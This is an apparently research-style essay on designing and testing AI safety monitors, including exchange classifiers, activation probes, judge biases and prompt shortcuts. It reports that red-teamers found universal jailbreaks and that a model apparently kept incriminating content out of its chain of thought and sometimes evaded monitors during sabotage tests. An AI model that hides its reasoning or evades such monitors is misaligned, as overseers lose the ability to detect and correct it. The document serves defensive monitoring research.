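A monitor that never receives the prompt can't misclassify a persona as a lie, as several of the lie probes did, but it can miss harmful responses that look harmless unless read with the request. Attackers can look for ways to produce such responses. Anthropic, the developer of Claude, ran into this problem with classifiers meant to stop people from getting help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

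### Replacing two classifiers with one

Anthropic's older system had an input classifier that read the prompt and an output classifier that read only the response. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) report in *Constitutional Classifiers++* that harmful responses could get past the output classifier when they were hard to interpret without the prompt. They replaced both classifiers with an exchange classifier, which assesses the prompt and then keeps assessing the conversation as the response appears. This classifier needed no special training, because the existing input classifier also worked well on whole exchanges.

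The team paid outside testers (red-teamers) to look for a single strategy that would get detailed answers to eight dangerous questions. An attack counted as a high-risk vulnerability if it worked on more than five of the questions. An answer counted only if it scored at least half as well for detail as an answer from a model without safeguards. The table includes two later systems that classify exchanges using less compute.

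| System | High-risk vulnerabilities | Red-team queries | Vulnerabilities per 100,000 queries | Compute, older system = 100 | Production traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 13 | 695,000 | 1.87 | 100 | 0.073% |
| One exchange classifier | 2 | 226,000 | 0.89 | 150 | 0.038% |
| Cascade of two exchange classifiers | 5 | 569,000 | 0.88 | 27.8 | 0.036% |
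| Probe followed by an exchange classifier | 1 | 198,000 | 0.51 | 3.5 | 0.050% |

The single exchange classifier had less than half the older system's rate of vulnerabilities. Four attacks on the older system worked on all eight questions, and they took an average of 27 hours to find. Only one attack on the exchange classifier worked on all eight, and it took 100 hours to find.

These counts are too small to establish that the exchange classifier was better. If the two systems had the same true rate, each of the 15 vulnerabilities would have a 226/921, or 24.5%, chance of being in the exchange classifier's share of the queries. The probability that at most two would be there is

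0.755¹⁵ + 15 × 0.245 × 0.755¹⁴ + 105 × 0.245² × 0.755¹³ ≈ 0.25

A difference at least this favourable to the exchange classifier would therefore occur by chance about a quarter of the time. The calculation also treats every vulnerability as an independent discovery, so the evidence is even weaker if one red-teamer found several related attacks.

Together, the three systems that read the exchange had 8 vulnerabilities in 993,000 queries, and the same calculation on these totals gives a probability of about 4.5%. But the two later systems used newer classifiers, and the team had also changed the rewards for red-teamers and half of the questions. The combined result is therefore better evidence that Anthropic's safeguards improved than that context caused the improvement.

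Even the original comparison changed more than the context. In the older system, a small internal model read the responses, while the exchange classifier was built on the larger Claude 3.5 Haiku. The larger model accounts for the 50% increase in compute, and it might have caught more attacks even without seeing the prompt. To separate the two effects, the team would have needed a Haiku-sized classifier that read only the response. The older system also protected a different model, Claude Sonnet 3.7 instead of Claude Opus 4. Cunningham and colleagues think this difference mattered little, because earlier work had found that robustness depends mainly on the classifier.

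The better argument for the exchange classifier, which doesn't depend on the counts, is that a response-only monitor has to give the same response the same verdict whatever the request was. The red-team results are consistent with attackers exploiting that limit, but they don't measure how much of the improvement came from removing it.

Red-teaming also differs from a shift to a new topic or format, because red-teamers can see which attempts fail and revise them. Kramár and colleagues tested long prompts, multi-turn conversations and adaptive attacks separately. Their new probe designs worked on long prompts but did not significantly reduce the success of adaptive attacks. A lie probe that works under every persona could similarly fail against an attacker. Anthropic's results don't show how an exchange classifier would handle an unfamiliar persona.

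### Making exchange classification cheaper

Anthropic reduced the compute required by using a cascade, in which a lightweight classifier screens everything and a more compute-intensive one checks only what the first flags. Attacks that the first classifier misses never reach the second, so Anthropic set the first classifier's threshold low enough to flag the vast majority of its internal red-team examples.

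In the first version, both stages were exchange classifiers. The smaller one was about a third the size of the larger and passed on roughly 10% of traffic. This system used 5.4 times less compute than the single exchange classifier, although a newer and better-optimized large classifier would have cut compute by a factor of three without any cascade. The first stage used about 77% of the system's compute because it had to read every exchange.

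The final version replaces that first stage with a linear probe on the activations of the model writing the response. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe on every layer of Gemma 3 27B, an open model, would need about 377,000 operations per token. A separate classifier with 4 billion parameters would need about 8 billion operations per token. Like other probes that read response tokens, Anthropic's is not blind to the context.

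The probe has to score a response while the model is still writing, although the training labels describe complete exchanges. Suppose two responses share a harmless opening and only one goes on to give dangerous instructions. Ordinary training would push the score for the opening towards 0.5, because it appears once with each label. The team avoided this by giving each position t in the response its own weight in the training loss:

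w_t = exp(z_t / τ) / Σ exp(z_k / τ)

Here z_t is the probe's raw score averaged over the latest 16 tokens, and τ controls how much more weight high scores get. A harmless opening that scores low gets little weight, so the probe can score it as harmless even when the response later becomes dangerous. A confident false alarm gets a large weight, which matters because one alarm can stop the whole response. Averaging and weighting together let fewer attacks through than either did alone. With activations from every layer, about 1.4% of attacks succeeded on a set of roughly 7,000 red-team exchanges.

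If the probe's score is high enough, a classifier built on Claude Haiku 4.5 reads the exchange, and the system combines the two raw scores:

z = 0.55 · z_probe + 0.45 · z_classifier

Combining the probe with the text classifier works well partly because they make different mistakes. On red-team exchanges, their scores were less correlated than those of two text classifiers. The combination also stopped more attacks than a pair of text classifiers and took less compute to run.

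The team ran the system on Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic in December 2025. The probe sent about 5.5% of it to the second stage, and the system flagged 0.05% overall. The paper compares this with 0.38% for the system Anthropic described in 2025. But the team's own version of that earlier design refused only 0.073%, so most of the apparent improvement came before the change to exchange classifiers.

Red-teamers spent an estimated 1,736 hours attacking the final system and found one high-risk vulnerability, which didn't work on all eight questions. With only one discovery, the 95% confidence interval is wide, running from almost zero to about 2.8 per 100,000 queries, which includes the older system's rate of 1.87. Attackers outside the paid programme, using automated tools and considerable effort, also found strategies that worked broadly against the earlier cascade.

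### Clues in the response

Even without the prompt, a monitor can rely on unreliable shortcuts in the response. Language researchers met this problem in natural language inference, where the task is usually to decide whether one sentence (the hypothesis) follows from another (the premise), contradicts it, or does neither. The label depends on both sentences, so a classifier that sees only the hypothesis should do poorly.

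*Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference* (Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues, 2018) trained such a classifier on ten datasets. On six of them, it did significantly better than always guessing the most common label. On SNLI, a large and popular dataset, it was right 69.0% of the time, compared with 34.3% for guessing the most common label. On another dataset, it reached 86.6%, beating the best published system, which had scored 80.6% with access to both sentences.

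The clues in SNLI came from how people had written the examples. Crowdworkers saw a photo caption and wrote one sentence for each label. In *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018) found that workers often used words such as "nobody" and "no" to write a contradiction. For a sentence that might or might not be true, they often added a purpose, such as "to catch a stick". Sentences that followed from the caption tended to be short. A simple classifier that used only the words and word pairs in the workers' sentences reached 67.0% accuracy.

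Full systems, which also see the premise, apparently relied on the same clues. Gururangan and colleagues split the test data by whether their hypothesis-only classifier had been right. The best of three full systems scored 93.4% where the classifier had been right and 72.7% where it had been wrong. Some examples in the second group may be harder to judge, but a drop of more than 20 points makes it likely that the systems used the clues.

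Removing the easy examples would not have solved the problem. If a team deletes every contradiction that contains "no", the word becomes a clue to the other two labels. Gururangan and colleagues suggest balancing such words across the labels instead.

A low score from a hypothesis-only classifier can also be misleading. In one of the ten datasets, the premise might be "People raise dogs because they are obedient", and the hypothesis replaces "they" with "dogs" or "people". A person can usually choose the right version without seeing the premise, yet Poliak and colleagues' classifier scored no better than guessing. It failed because it was small and trained on a few thousand examples, so a larger model might succeed. A designer who tests whether responses reveal the label should therefore use a classifier about as capable as the planned monitor.

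### Judges that reward an apology

Models often apologize when they refuse, so an apology tends to accompany a safe response even though it doesn't make the response safe. In *Safer or Luckier?*, Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant (2025) tested whether model judges rely on apologies when judging safety. They used 11 judges, 576 prompts on subjects such as misinformation and self-harm, and 2,303 pairs of responses that safety annotators had compared.

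In one test, each judge received a response and a copy with an apology added at the start. For example, one copy said that a chatbot could not respond to the request, then provided the requested tweets claiming that chemtrails are real. The judge could choose either version or call a tie, and a tie was the correct answer. The score is the percentage of times the judge chose the apologetic version minus the percentage of times it chose the original.

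The other test compared responses from two different models, as a developer might when deciding which model is safer. Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant added the apology to all of one model's responses and measured the change in its win rate in percentage points. They also measured how much the order of the two responses mattered. The table shows results for seven of the judges.

| Judge | Preference for the apology in near-identical pairs | Change in win rate from the apology | Change in win rate from appearing first | Agreement with annotators |
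|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | +97 | +15 | −4 | 67% |
| GPT-4o | +83 | +13 | −15 | 68% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | +67 | +10 | −29 | 66% |
| Llama 3 70B | +66 | +6 | +18 | 71% |
| Mistral Large | +39 | +1 | −12 | 68% |
| Command R Plus | −2 | +1 | +13 | 62% |
| Command R | −49 | −8 | 0 | 62% |

The near-identical pairs exaggerate the practical problem, because even a slight preference can decide every comparison when nothing else differs. The changes in win rate are a better measure of the problem in practice, and a change of 10 to 15 points could still reverse which of two models is judged safer.

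Other additions had less effect. Many judges disliked a fake citation, and a friendly offer of further help changed win rates by at most 2 points. Lengthening a response without changing its meaning also had little effect, although researchers often assume that judges prefer long answers.

How often a judge agreed with people did not reliably predict how well it resisted these clues. Command R Plus tied for the lowest agreement, but the apology barely affected it. If most safe responses in a test set contain an apology, a judge can agree with the annotators just by detecting apologies. A majority vote of three judges, two of which had opposite order biases, reduced the problem but did not remove it.

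The apology influenced the judges even though they also saw the user's request. Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant did not repeat the test without the request, so it is unclear whether a response-only judge would do worse. The judges were models from 2024, and newer ones may have different biases.

### Reward models that receive the prompt and barely use it

Reward models show how a classifier can receive both texts and still behave much like a response-only monitor. Developers use a reward model to train a language model, by having it score responses according to how much people would like them. It learns from pairs of responses to the same prompt, one of which a person preferred. If r(x, y) is the score for response y to prompt x, the standard model of the probability that a person prefers y₁ to y₂ is

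P(y₁ preferred) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂))

Training increases this probability for the response the person chose. But each pair of responses usually appears with only one prompt, so the reward model can learn to separate the two responses without using the prompt.

*Information-Theoretic Reward Decomposition for Generalizable RLHF* (Mao, Xu and colleagues, 2025) tested how much a reward model built on Llama 3 8B relies on the prompt. It measured the gap between the model's scores for the two responses in each pair, first with the real prompt and then with random prompts from the same dataset. The gaps stayed centred on their original values. Some of this may be reasonable, since a clear, polite response can be better than a garbled one whatever the question was. But a model that used the prompt heavily should have changed its preferences much more.

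To measure the problem, Mao and colleagues split the score gap for each pair into a part g that depends only on the responses and a remainder that depends on the prompt too. They choose g so that the remainder favours neither response on average:

average over prompts of σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂) − g) = ½

The average gives more weight to prompts that were more likely to produce both responses. Suppose only two prompts are possible and they are equally likely. If the score gap is 3 with one prompt and 1 with the other, g is 2, so most of the preference doesn't depend on the prompt. If the gaps are 2 and −2, g is 0. A reward model that had learned the hint-matching rule would show the second pattern, because the preferred answer changes with the hint.

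Mao and colleagues then changed the training to focus on pairs with a small g, where the model was not already relying on a preference based on the responses alone. They tested this on data in which people had chosen the longer response 80% of the time. Average accuracy on RewardBench, a standard test for reward models, rose from 50.6% with ordinary training to 55.8%. In a larger experiment with 300,000 pairs and an 8-billion-parameter model, average accuracy rose from 72% to 82%, and accuracy on the safety questions rose from 67% to 81%.

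Another experiment shows that giving the same responses opposite labels may not be enough to make a model use the prompt properly. The team copied some of the pairs, added an instruction to the prompt asking for the longest or shortest possible response, and reversed the preference to match. A model that used the instruction could have learned both versions. Ordinary training instead produced a strong preference for the responses people had originally rejected, and accuracy fell from 52.0% without the added pairs to 46.4% with them. The new training method recovered most of the loss, reaching 51.6%. The reward model had only about a billion parameters, so a larger one might have handled the conflict better.

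A more direct way to make a reward model consider the prompt is to measure whether the response is about that prompt. In *Robust Reward Modeling for Large Language Models via Causal Decomposition*, Lu, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained a decoder to predict a representation of the prompt from the response. A small prediction error suggests that the response is on topic, so they used the error as an extra training signal. Accuracy on RewardBench rose from 83.22% to 86.83% for a 9-billion-parameter model.

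Relevance is a poor measure of safety because a refusal may say little about the request, while a detailed harmful answer is on topic. Lu and colleagues found that safe refusals could look off-topic, and they switched off the relevance signal when it disagreed too strongly with the human preference. On its own, the decoder did no better than chance at identifying which of two responses people had preferred. A safety monitor needs to use the prompt to interpret the response, not just check that the two are about the same thing.

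### What developers' monitors read

Developers' documents from 2026 describe monitors that read much more than the final response. Google DeepMind used the findings of Kramár and colleagues when it deployed probes for cyberattack misuse in Gemini. The probes in that study read what users send, including multi-turn conversations, and the team left probing Gemini's responses for future work.

OpenAI's monitors use several kinds of context. The GPT-5.5 system card lists a "conversation monitor" among the protections against cyberattacks. *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that for GPT-5.6, OpenAI added classifiers that read activations. For GPT-6 Astra, it made its safeguards better at using information from several conversations and gave monitors more context for high-risk users.

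Harmful intent may not be visible in any single message. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes tests on self-harm and violence in which the intent becomes clear only from the broader conversation. A safeguard called "safety context" combines warning signs from separate conversations. Even a monitor that received both the current prompt and the response would miss some of these cases without the earlier context.

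When Astra works as an agent, OpenAI's classifiers also check its reasoning and actions for unauthorized behaviour and can stop a task automatically. Inside OpenAI, monitoring covers the full record of each run, including the chain of thought (the reasoning a model writes before it acts). OpenAI warns that these checks may interrupt legitimate work, especially during long agent runs.

These documents are evidence of what developers chose to build, but OpenAI and Google DeepMind don't report how much each kind of context improved detection. Text that misleads a monitor can come from the model as well as from an attacker. OpenAI found that Astra had more control over its chain of thought than GPT-5.6 Sol and was less likely to include incriminating information in it. When testers told Astra to carry out certain sabotage tasks, it could sometimes evade OpenAI's internal monitors.

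## Testing and repairing a monitor that relies on context

A designer can measure what the context contributes by training several monitors on the same labels and changing only what they read. The procedure has five steps:

1. Train a prompt-only baseline, a classifier that reads the context and nothing else.
2. Train a context-blind monitor, a response-token monitor and an exchange monitor on the same examples.
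3. Test all four on familiar data and on whole datasets left out of training.
4. Change the prompt, keep the response, and check whether the verdict changes only when it should.
5. Compare recall at the same false positive rate.

### The prompt-only baseline

Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory*, define this baseline formally for monitors that read a model's reasoning. Their prompt-only monitor is any rule that maps a prompt to a probability for each label without using anything the model wrote. They compare the best possible monitor of this kind with the best possible monitor that also reads the reasoning. The gain in accuracy is the uplift δ, and they prove that

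0 ≤ δ ≤ √(2 · I(Y;Z|X))

where X is the prompt, Z is the reasoning and Y is the label. Information is in nats here, and one bit is 0.69 nats. The inequality holds for any extra input, so we can replace the reasoning with the response R, write C for the input context, and get two gains to measure:

gain from the response = accuracy(C,R) − accuracy(C) ≤ √(2 · I(Y;R|C))
gain from the context = accuracy(C,R) − accuracy(R) ≤ √(2 · I(Y;C|R))

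In the flat-earther data, the prompt alone gives 100% accuracy, so adding the response gains nothing. In the hint-matching example with balanced hints, adding either the prompt or the response to the other raises accuracy by 50 points.

The bound is too loose to replace an experiment, since even 0.02 bits allows a gain of up to 17 points. It also describes ideal monitors, while a trained monitor may use the extra text badly and lose accuracy. Anwar and colleagues note that the uplift depends on both the task and the model that writes the text, so a team should measure it again after updating the model.

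A team has to train this baseline separately. Deleting the response from an exchange monitor's input at test time is easier but can give a misleading score. For *Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation* (2026), Mishra, Aggarwal and colleagues collected 41,944 responses from seven open models to about 6,000 prompts; 3.7% of the responses were harmful. They trained five classifiers on prompts and responses together, then tested them with and without the response. They measured the area under the precision–recall curve, on which guessing scores about 0.036 here.

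Llama Guard scored 0.885 with the response, the highest of the five classifiers, but 0.052 without it. The other four scored between 0.38 and 0.51 on the same prompts without the response, which suggests that the prompts carry some information. Llama Guard probably failed because it had never been trained on exchanges with the response missing. Mishra and colleagues acknowledge that a classifier trained on prompts alone might do better than any of these.

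The baseline must also learn to predict the response labels. In the same data, these matched the prompt labels only 50.5% of the time, mostly because models often gave safe answers to malicious prompts. A baseline trained to recognize malicious prompts would therefore be predicting something different from the monitor.

A designer could try to list the clues in the prompts instead of training a baseline, but would probably miss some. *Quantifying Genuine Awareness in Hallucination Prediction Beyond Question-Side Shortcuts* (2025) describes this problem for classifiers that predict whether a model will answer a question correctly. The question's subject and format both help predict the label, but other clues are likely to go unnoticed, so the paper estimates the total effect of all the clues.

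In common safety datasets, the prompt alone can help predict whether the response is labeled safe. Kadadekar (2026), in *A Safe Prototype Is Not a Safety Direction*, tested this on two datasets with human labels, BeaverTails and PKU-SafeRLHF, using four encoders, which are models that turn a text into a vector. Scores based only on the prompt predicted the response's label with an AUROC of 0.68 to 0.83. No prompt appeared in both the training and the test data, so the scores did not come from repeated prompts. When Kadadekar kept only prompts that had both a safe and an unsafe response, the AUROC fell to between 0.52 and 0.55 on BeaverTails and to exactly 0.5 on PKU-SafeRLHF, where every remaining prompt had one response of each kind.

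### Four monitors with the same labels

| Monitor | What it reads | What its score adds to the comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt-only | The context | How far the context gives away the label |
| Context-blind | The response text, or activations from re-encoding the response alone | What the response's words reveal |
| Response-token | The original activations at the response tokens | What attention has added to those words |
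| Exchange | The context and the response | What both provide together |

The monitors being compared should differ only in what they see. A team using text can train the same classifier three times, once each on the context alone, the response alone and the whole exchange. A team using activations should keep the model, layer and type of probe the same, and give every version the same number of tuning attempts. In Anthropic's comparison, the exchange classifier was also larger, so its size may account for some of any difference in results.

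No published study appears to train matched response-only and exchange monitors and test both under distribution shift. The closest is Kadadekar's comparison, which used the same labels, encoders and scoring rule for both inputs. The score measures how much closer a text's vector is to the average safe example than to the average unsafe one. Response-only scores had a higher AUROC than exchange scores in 11 of 12 encoder-dataset combinations, by 0.010 to 0.074.

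This is weak evidence against exchange monitors. The scoring rule can't compare a response with its prompt, so the prompt mostly adds noise to the vector. The encoders also cut off text after 256 to 512 tokens, so including the prompt leaves less room for the response. Training and test examples came from the same datasets, so the comparison doesn't show which monitor would work better on new prompts.

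Tests also need simple baselines computed from the response. Kadadekar found that 12 style features, such as length, punctuation and list use, gave an AUROC of 0.56 to 0.64. *Grounding Probes* (2026), a study of probes that detect unsupported claims, reports an AUROC of 0.664 for length alone and 0.894 for the probe. Among responses of similar length, the probe still scored 0.881, so length explains little of its performance.

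### Leaving out whole datasets

Test examples from the same sources as the training data contain the same shortcuts. In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Max Fomin measured how much this inflates the scores of linear probes that detect malicious prompts. The benchmark contains about 105,000 prompts, 47% of them malicious, from 18 public datasets. The malicious prompts include direct harmful requests, injected instructions and attempts to extract a password, and the benign ones include ordinary questions and office emails.

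Fomin first used five-fold cross-validation, which splits the pooled data into five parts and tests on each part after training on the other four. Fomin then held out one dataset at a time, treating two datasets that shared a system prompt as one.

| Model whose activations the probe read | AUROC, cross-validation | AUROC, datasets left out | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.996 | 0.912 | 8.4 |
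| Gemma 3 27B | 0.999 | 0.920 | 8.0 |
| Qwen 3.5 4B | 0.998 | 0.845 | 15.4 |
| Qwen 3.5 2B | 0.998 | 0.829 | 16.5 |

The figures for left-out datasets pool the scores of 17 separately trained probes, because a dataset that contains only malicious prompts has no AUROC of its own. Some of the gap may come from probes that rank prompts well within a dataset but score them on different scales. Accuracy on individual datasets also fell, by very different amounts. For Llama, leaving out the whole dataset lowered accuracy from 94.5% to 69.1% on one mixed collection of attacks and benign prompts, but only from 97.9% to 96.7% on another. Results also varied between models. The Llama probe caught 98.9% of the attacks in InjecAgent, a set of injected tool outputs, while the probe for the smaller Qwen model caught none.

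A classifier could identify which dataset a prompt came from 89.1% of the time using the same activations used by the Llama probe, compared with about 6% for guessing. Six datasets contain only malicious prompts and five contain only benign ones, so recognizing one of these reveals the label. Single-class datasets explain only part of the problem, because on five datasets with a reasonable mix of both classes, accuracy at separating malicious from benign prompts was still 12.5 points lower when the dataset was absent from training.

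Fomin's probes read the end of the user's message, and their labels describe the prompt. The study is therefore evidence that shortcuts in the context can be very strong. It did not test any response-only monitors, so it does not show that they do better.

Leaving out one dataset can be too easy a test if a similar dataset stays in the training data. When Fomin left out AdvBench and HarmBench together, which both contain direct harmful requests, accuracy on them fell from 71.1% to 44.6%. A team should group datasets by how they were made and leave out a whole group at a time. A team with only one dataset can leave out a language or a format, as Tillman and Mossing did when they tested probes across English and other languages, and across conversations and plain text.

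The team should also hold out some of the models that wrote the responses. *Grounding Probes* reports that doing this lowered AUROC by only about 0.02, but its probes read the activations of a separate observer model, which stayed the same.

### Seven repairs that did not close the gap

Fomin tried six repairs on Llama and one on Gemma. The table shows how each changed overall accuracy on left-out datasets.

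| Repair | Change in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Train the representation to hide the dataset from a second classifier | +0.4 |
| Remove the 16 directions that best identify the dataset | −1.75 |
| Weight each example by 1 / dataset size | −1.0 |
| Weight each example by 1 / √(dataset size) | −0.5 |
| Balance the categories of attack | −0.8 |
| Balance malicious and benign examples | 0.0 or −0.1 |
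| Delete features identified as shortcuts (Gemma) | +0.7 |

None of these changes is large compared with the drops on individual datasets. Training the representation to hide the dataset was also unstable, raising accuracy by 13 points on one dataset and lowering it by 9 on another. Fomin did not search every setting, so a better version of one of these methods may exist.

The failure of the second repair, called subspace projection, is the most informative. Fomin trained a classifier to identify the dataset, found the 16 directions in activation space that it relied on most, and removed them from every activation vector h:

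h′ = h − Σ (h · u_k) u_k

Here u₁ to u₁₆ are perpendicular vectors of length 1. The subtraction removes the vector's components along those directions, including any information they carry about whether the prompt is malicious. In the original probe, 9.2% of the weight vector's norm lay inside the removed subspace, compared with 0.4% for a random subspace of the same size. Removing 16 random directions changed accuracy by only 0.02 points, so the loss in accuracy came from removing these particular directions.

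The average also combines large effects in opposite directions. Projection raised accuracy by 21.4 points on a set of email injections and lowered it by 34.4 points on InjecAgent. Some overlap between dataset and label is unavoidable when most datasets contain only one class, because the features that distinguish a set of attacks from a set of cooking questions also help distinguish malicious from benign. The team would need more varied data to separate dataset from label.

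Deleting individual features had little effect, for the related reason that the remaining features carried much of the same information. Fomin extracted the features with a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks an activation vector into many features, only a few of which are active at once. Fomin counted a feature as a shortcut if its weight in the probe fell by more than half or changed sign when some dataset was left out of training. Of the 50 most heavily weighted features, 14 were shortcuts on Llama and 22 on Gemma. Deleting the 14 on Llama changed AUROC by only 0.1 points.

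### Changing the prompt under a fixed response

Datasets differ in more than their prompts, so scores on left-out datasets can't establish that the prompt caused a failure. A more direct test is to keep the response the same and change only the prompt. In *Safety Reconstructed*, Gert Lek and colleagues paired each of 250 safe responses with a safe prompt and then with an unsafe one, and had eight guard models classify the response.

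| Guard model | Rise in "unsafe" verdicts with the unsafe prompt, in points |
|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard | 42.4 |
| WildGuard | 30.8 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 20.8 |
| Granite Guardian | 14.0 |
| Llama Guard 4 | 13.2 |
| LLaDA-Guard (the paper's own) | 6.0 |
| NemoGuard | 0.4 |
| ShieldGemma | 0.0 |

NemoGuard and ShieldGemma have a separate template for judging responses, which makes the task clearer. ShieldGemma's result needs some caution, because a monitor that rarely flags anything would also score close to zero. In the paper's main tests, two of the three ShieldGemma sizes had F1 scores below 30 on two sets of responses. A team should therefore report recall alongside the effect of swapping prompts.

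The test also assumes that the response is still safe after the swap. That holds for a polite refusal but not for "Yes, I completely agree", so people have to label the new exchange whenever the behaviour may be relational. The team should then count how often the monitor gets both versions right. In the hint-matching example, a monitor that ignores the hint is right on 50% of single exchanges but on 0% of pairs, because it gives the same verdict even though the correct label changes.

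For a response-token monitor, the team has to rerun the model on the new prompt followed by the old response, because the original activations still reflect the old prompt. Inserting text can itself affect a probe's score. To measure how much the score moves for reasons unrelated to the context's content, the team also needs a control in which it rewords the prompt without changing its meaning.

### Comparing recall and interpreting the results

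The team should compare the monitors' recall at the same false positive rate, which a shared threshold doesn't guarantee. In *When Benchmarks Lie*, a threshold of 0.5 on Llama gave a false positive rate of 0.4% on one held-out set of ordinary instructions and 17.4% on another of office emails. The threshold that gave the best F1 ranged from 0.01 to 0.73 across datasets.

AUROC and recall can also rank monitors differently. In *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*, Tyagi and Heimersheim (2025) trained probes to detect spam emails using one to ten examples of spam. Training with 1,750 ordinary emails instead of a balanced set raised recall at a 1% false positive rate by an average of 9.3 points on new emails from the same source. On text-message spam, the same change raised AUROC by 0.012 but lowered recall by 3.1 points.

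A team can compare monitors fairly by setting each one's threshold on the left-out dataset's acceptable responses. It should also apply the threshold from the familiar data to the left-out dataset and record the false positive rate, because it won't have labels for new traffic after deployment. The team should average AUROC over datasets, since pooling them gives a monitor credit for distinguishing datasets with more bad responses from those with fewer. *Grounding Probes* reports an AUROC of 0.924 for its main detector on pooled data and 0.901 averaged over tasks.

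| Result | Likely meaning | Choice |
|---|---|---|
| The exchange monitor beats the context-blind one on familiar and left-out data, and its verdicts change correctly in the swap test | The context is evidence | Show the context |
| The exchange monitor leads on familiar data and loses on left-out data, where the prompt-only baseline also drops | The context is a shortcut | Hide the context, or repair the monitor and test again |
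| The exchange and context-blind monitors do equally well everywhere | The label doesn't need the context, or the monitor isn't using it | Check the relational cases, then take the cheaper monitor |
| The response-token monitor fails on the same prompts as the exchange monitor | Attention has carried the shortcut into the response tokens | Use text or re-encode the response |
| All monitors that read the response fail on left-out data | The responses contain shortcuts too, or the training data is too narrow | Collect more varied data before choosing |

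A prompt-only baseline that stays accurate on left-out datasets is harder to interpret. The prompt may be a stable signal worth keeping, but the monitor could still be flagging requests instead of responses. Testing the monitor on safe and unsafe responses to the same prompt would distinguish the two.

### A worked decision

The numbers in this example are invented. A team wants to detect harmful medical advice. It has trained a context-blind text classifier and an exchange classifier of the same size. The team's prompt-only baseline has an AUROC of 0.86 on familiar data and 0.58 on four left-out datasets. The familiar test has 500 harmful responses, and each left-out dataset has 125.

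| Invented result | Context-blind | Exchange |
|---|---|---|
| Recall on familiar data at a 1% false positive rate | 80% | 90% |
| Recall on left-out datasets at a 1% false positive rate | 74% | 61% |
| False positive rate on left-out datasets with the old threshold | 1.4% | 4.9% |
| Verdicts that change after a swap that leaves the label the same | 0% | 18% |

The team first checks whether chance could explain the differences. If a monitor's recall is p on n harmful responses, its standard error is

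√(p(1 − p)/n) = √(0.8 × 0.2/500) = 0.018

or 1.8 points. A 95% confidence interval for the recall of 80% therefore runs from about 76.5% to 83.5%. Several responses to the same prompt would make the true error larger, and Kadadekar allows for this by resampling whole prompts instead of single responses.

Both monitors scored the same responses, so the team can compare them case by case. On the left-out datasets, 110 harmful responses were caught only by the context-blind monitor and 45 only by the exchange monitor. The difference is 65 out of 500, or 13 points, and its standard error is

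√(110 + 45 − 65²/500) / 500 = 0.024

The 95% interval for the context-blind monitor's lead on new responses from the same four datasets is about 8 to 18 points. Its lead on the individual datasets was 20.0, 16.8, 14.4 and 0.8 points. Treating these four numbers as the sample gives an interval from −0.5 to 26.5 points for the average lead across similar datasets. More responses from the same sources would barely narrow this second interval, so the labelling budget would be better spent on a fifth and sixth dataset.

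The evidence still favours hiding the context. The exchange monitor's recall is 10 points higher on familiar data and 13 points lower elsewhere, so by the earlier break-even calculation its average is higher only if less than about 43% of harmful responses come from unfamiliar contexts. The share is unlikely to be that low, because the team expects people to rewrite their prompts to avoid detection.

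Before deciding, the team reads the 45 responses that only the exchange monitor caught. Annotators had called 30 of them harmful only after seeing the question, as with "Yes, that dose is fine". No context-blind monitor can identify these reliably. The team therefore uses the context-blind monitor for automatic alarms, keeps the exchange monitor for a second check, and starts work on a repair.

### Comparing the repairs

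The two running examples are a useful first test of a repair, because the monitor should stop following the context cue in the 80/90 example but has to keep using the context in hint matching. The table gives the accuracy of an ideal monitor after each repair.

| Repair | 80/90 example after the context cue drops to 50% | Hint matching |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 100% |
| Hide the context completely | 80% | 50% |
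| Train on good and bad responses to the same context | 80% | 100% |
| Hide the prompt in half of the training examples | 50% when the prompt is present | 100% when the prompt is present |
| Invariance penalty, with enough suitable domains | 80% | 100% |
| Subtract the prompt-only score | 80% | 100% |

Same-context pairs address the problem in the training data. If every prompt has as many good responses as bad ones, the prompt alone can't predict the label, but the monitor can still use it to interpret the response. The lie probes that held up best when true and false answers shared a persona were trained on this kind of data. Pairing formats with purposes also helped test-awareness probes.

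Teams can often collect such pairs by sampling several responses to each prompt. In Mishra and colleagues' data, 509 prompts led at least one of the seven models to give a harmful response, but only 18 led all seven to do so, so about 490 prompts had both harmful and harmless responses. But the Gemma models gave harmful responses more than twice as often as the Llama models, so a monitor could learn to recognize Gemma's style instead of harmfulness. Taking both responses in a pair from the same model avoids this.

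Synthetic responses can introduce a similar shortcut. Tyagi and Heimersheim had a language model write extra spam examples, and doubling the positives this way helped about as much as doubling them with real examples. Increasing them 10 or 20 times made the probes worse, apparently because the probes learned the style of the generated text. Same-context pairs won't remove this shortcut if a language model wrote only the bad responses.

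Hiding the prompt in some training examples is easier, but it doesn't stop the monitor from using the shortcut when the prompt is present, because the monitor learns separate rules for exchanges with and without a prompt. The method is still useful if the team plans to remove the prompt in unfamiliar deployments. Llama Guard's failure without the response suggests that a monitor may handle a missing input badly unless it was trained on examples that lack that input.

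Replacing prompts at random weakens the shortcut. In the 80/90 example, replacing more than a quarter of the prompts lowers the context cue's accuracy in training below 80%, so the best rule follows the response cue. The team can do this only where the label doesn't depend on the context, because random prompts would otherwise make many labels wrong.

Invariance penalties handle both examples in theory, but they need many suitable domains, and a method can satisfy the penalty and still rely on context. Fomin's results from hiding the dataset from a second classifier are another reason for caution. A penalty is worth trying once the team has improved its data, with ordinary training as the comparison.

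The prompt-only baseline can also become part of the repair. Bayes' rule divides an ideal exchange monitor's score into two parts:

log-odds(bad | C,R) = log-odds(bad | C) + log(P(R | C,bad) / P(R | C,acceptable))

The first part is the prompt-only score, and the second is the evidence from the response, interpreted in its context. Lek and colleagues' LLaDA-Guard is built to estimate only the second part. It hides some of the response's words and measures how well a language model restores them when the label is "unsafe" and when it is "safe". This may be why swapping prompts affected LLaDA-Guard less than it affected most of the other guards, although the swaps still changed 6% of its verdicts. LLaDA-Guard normally needs six passes, three for each label.

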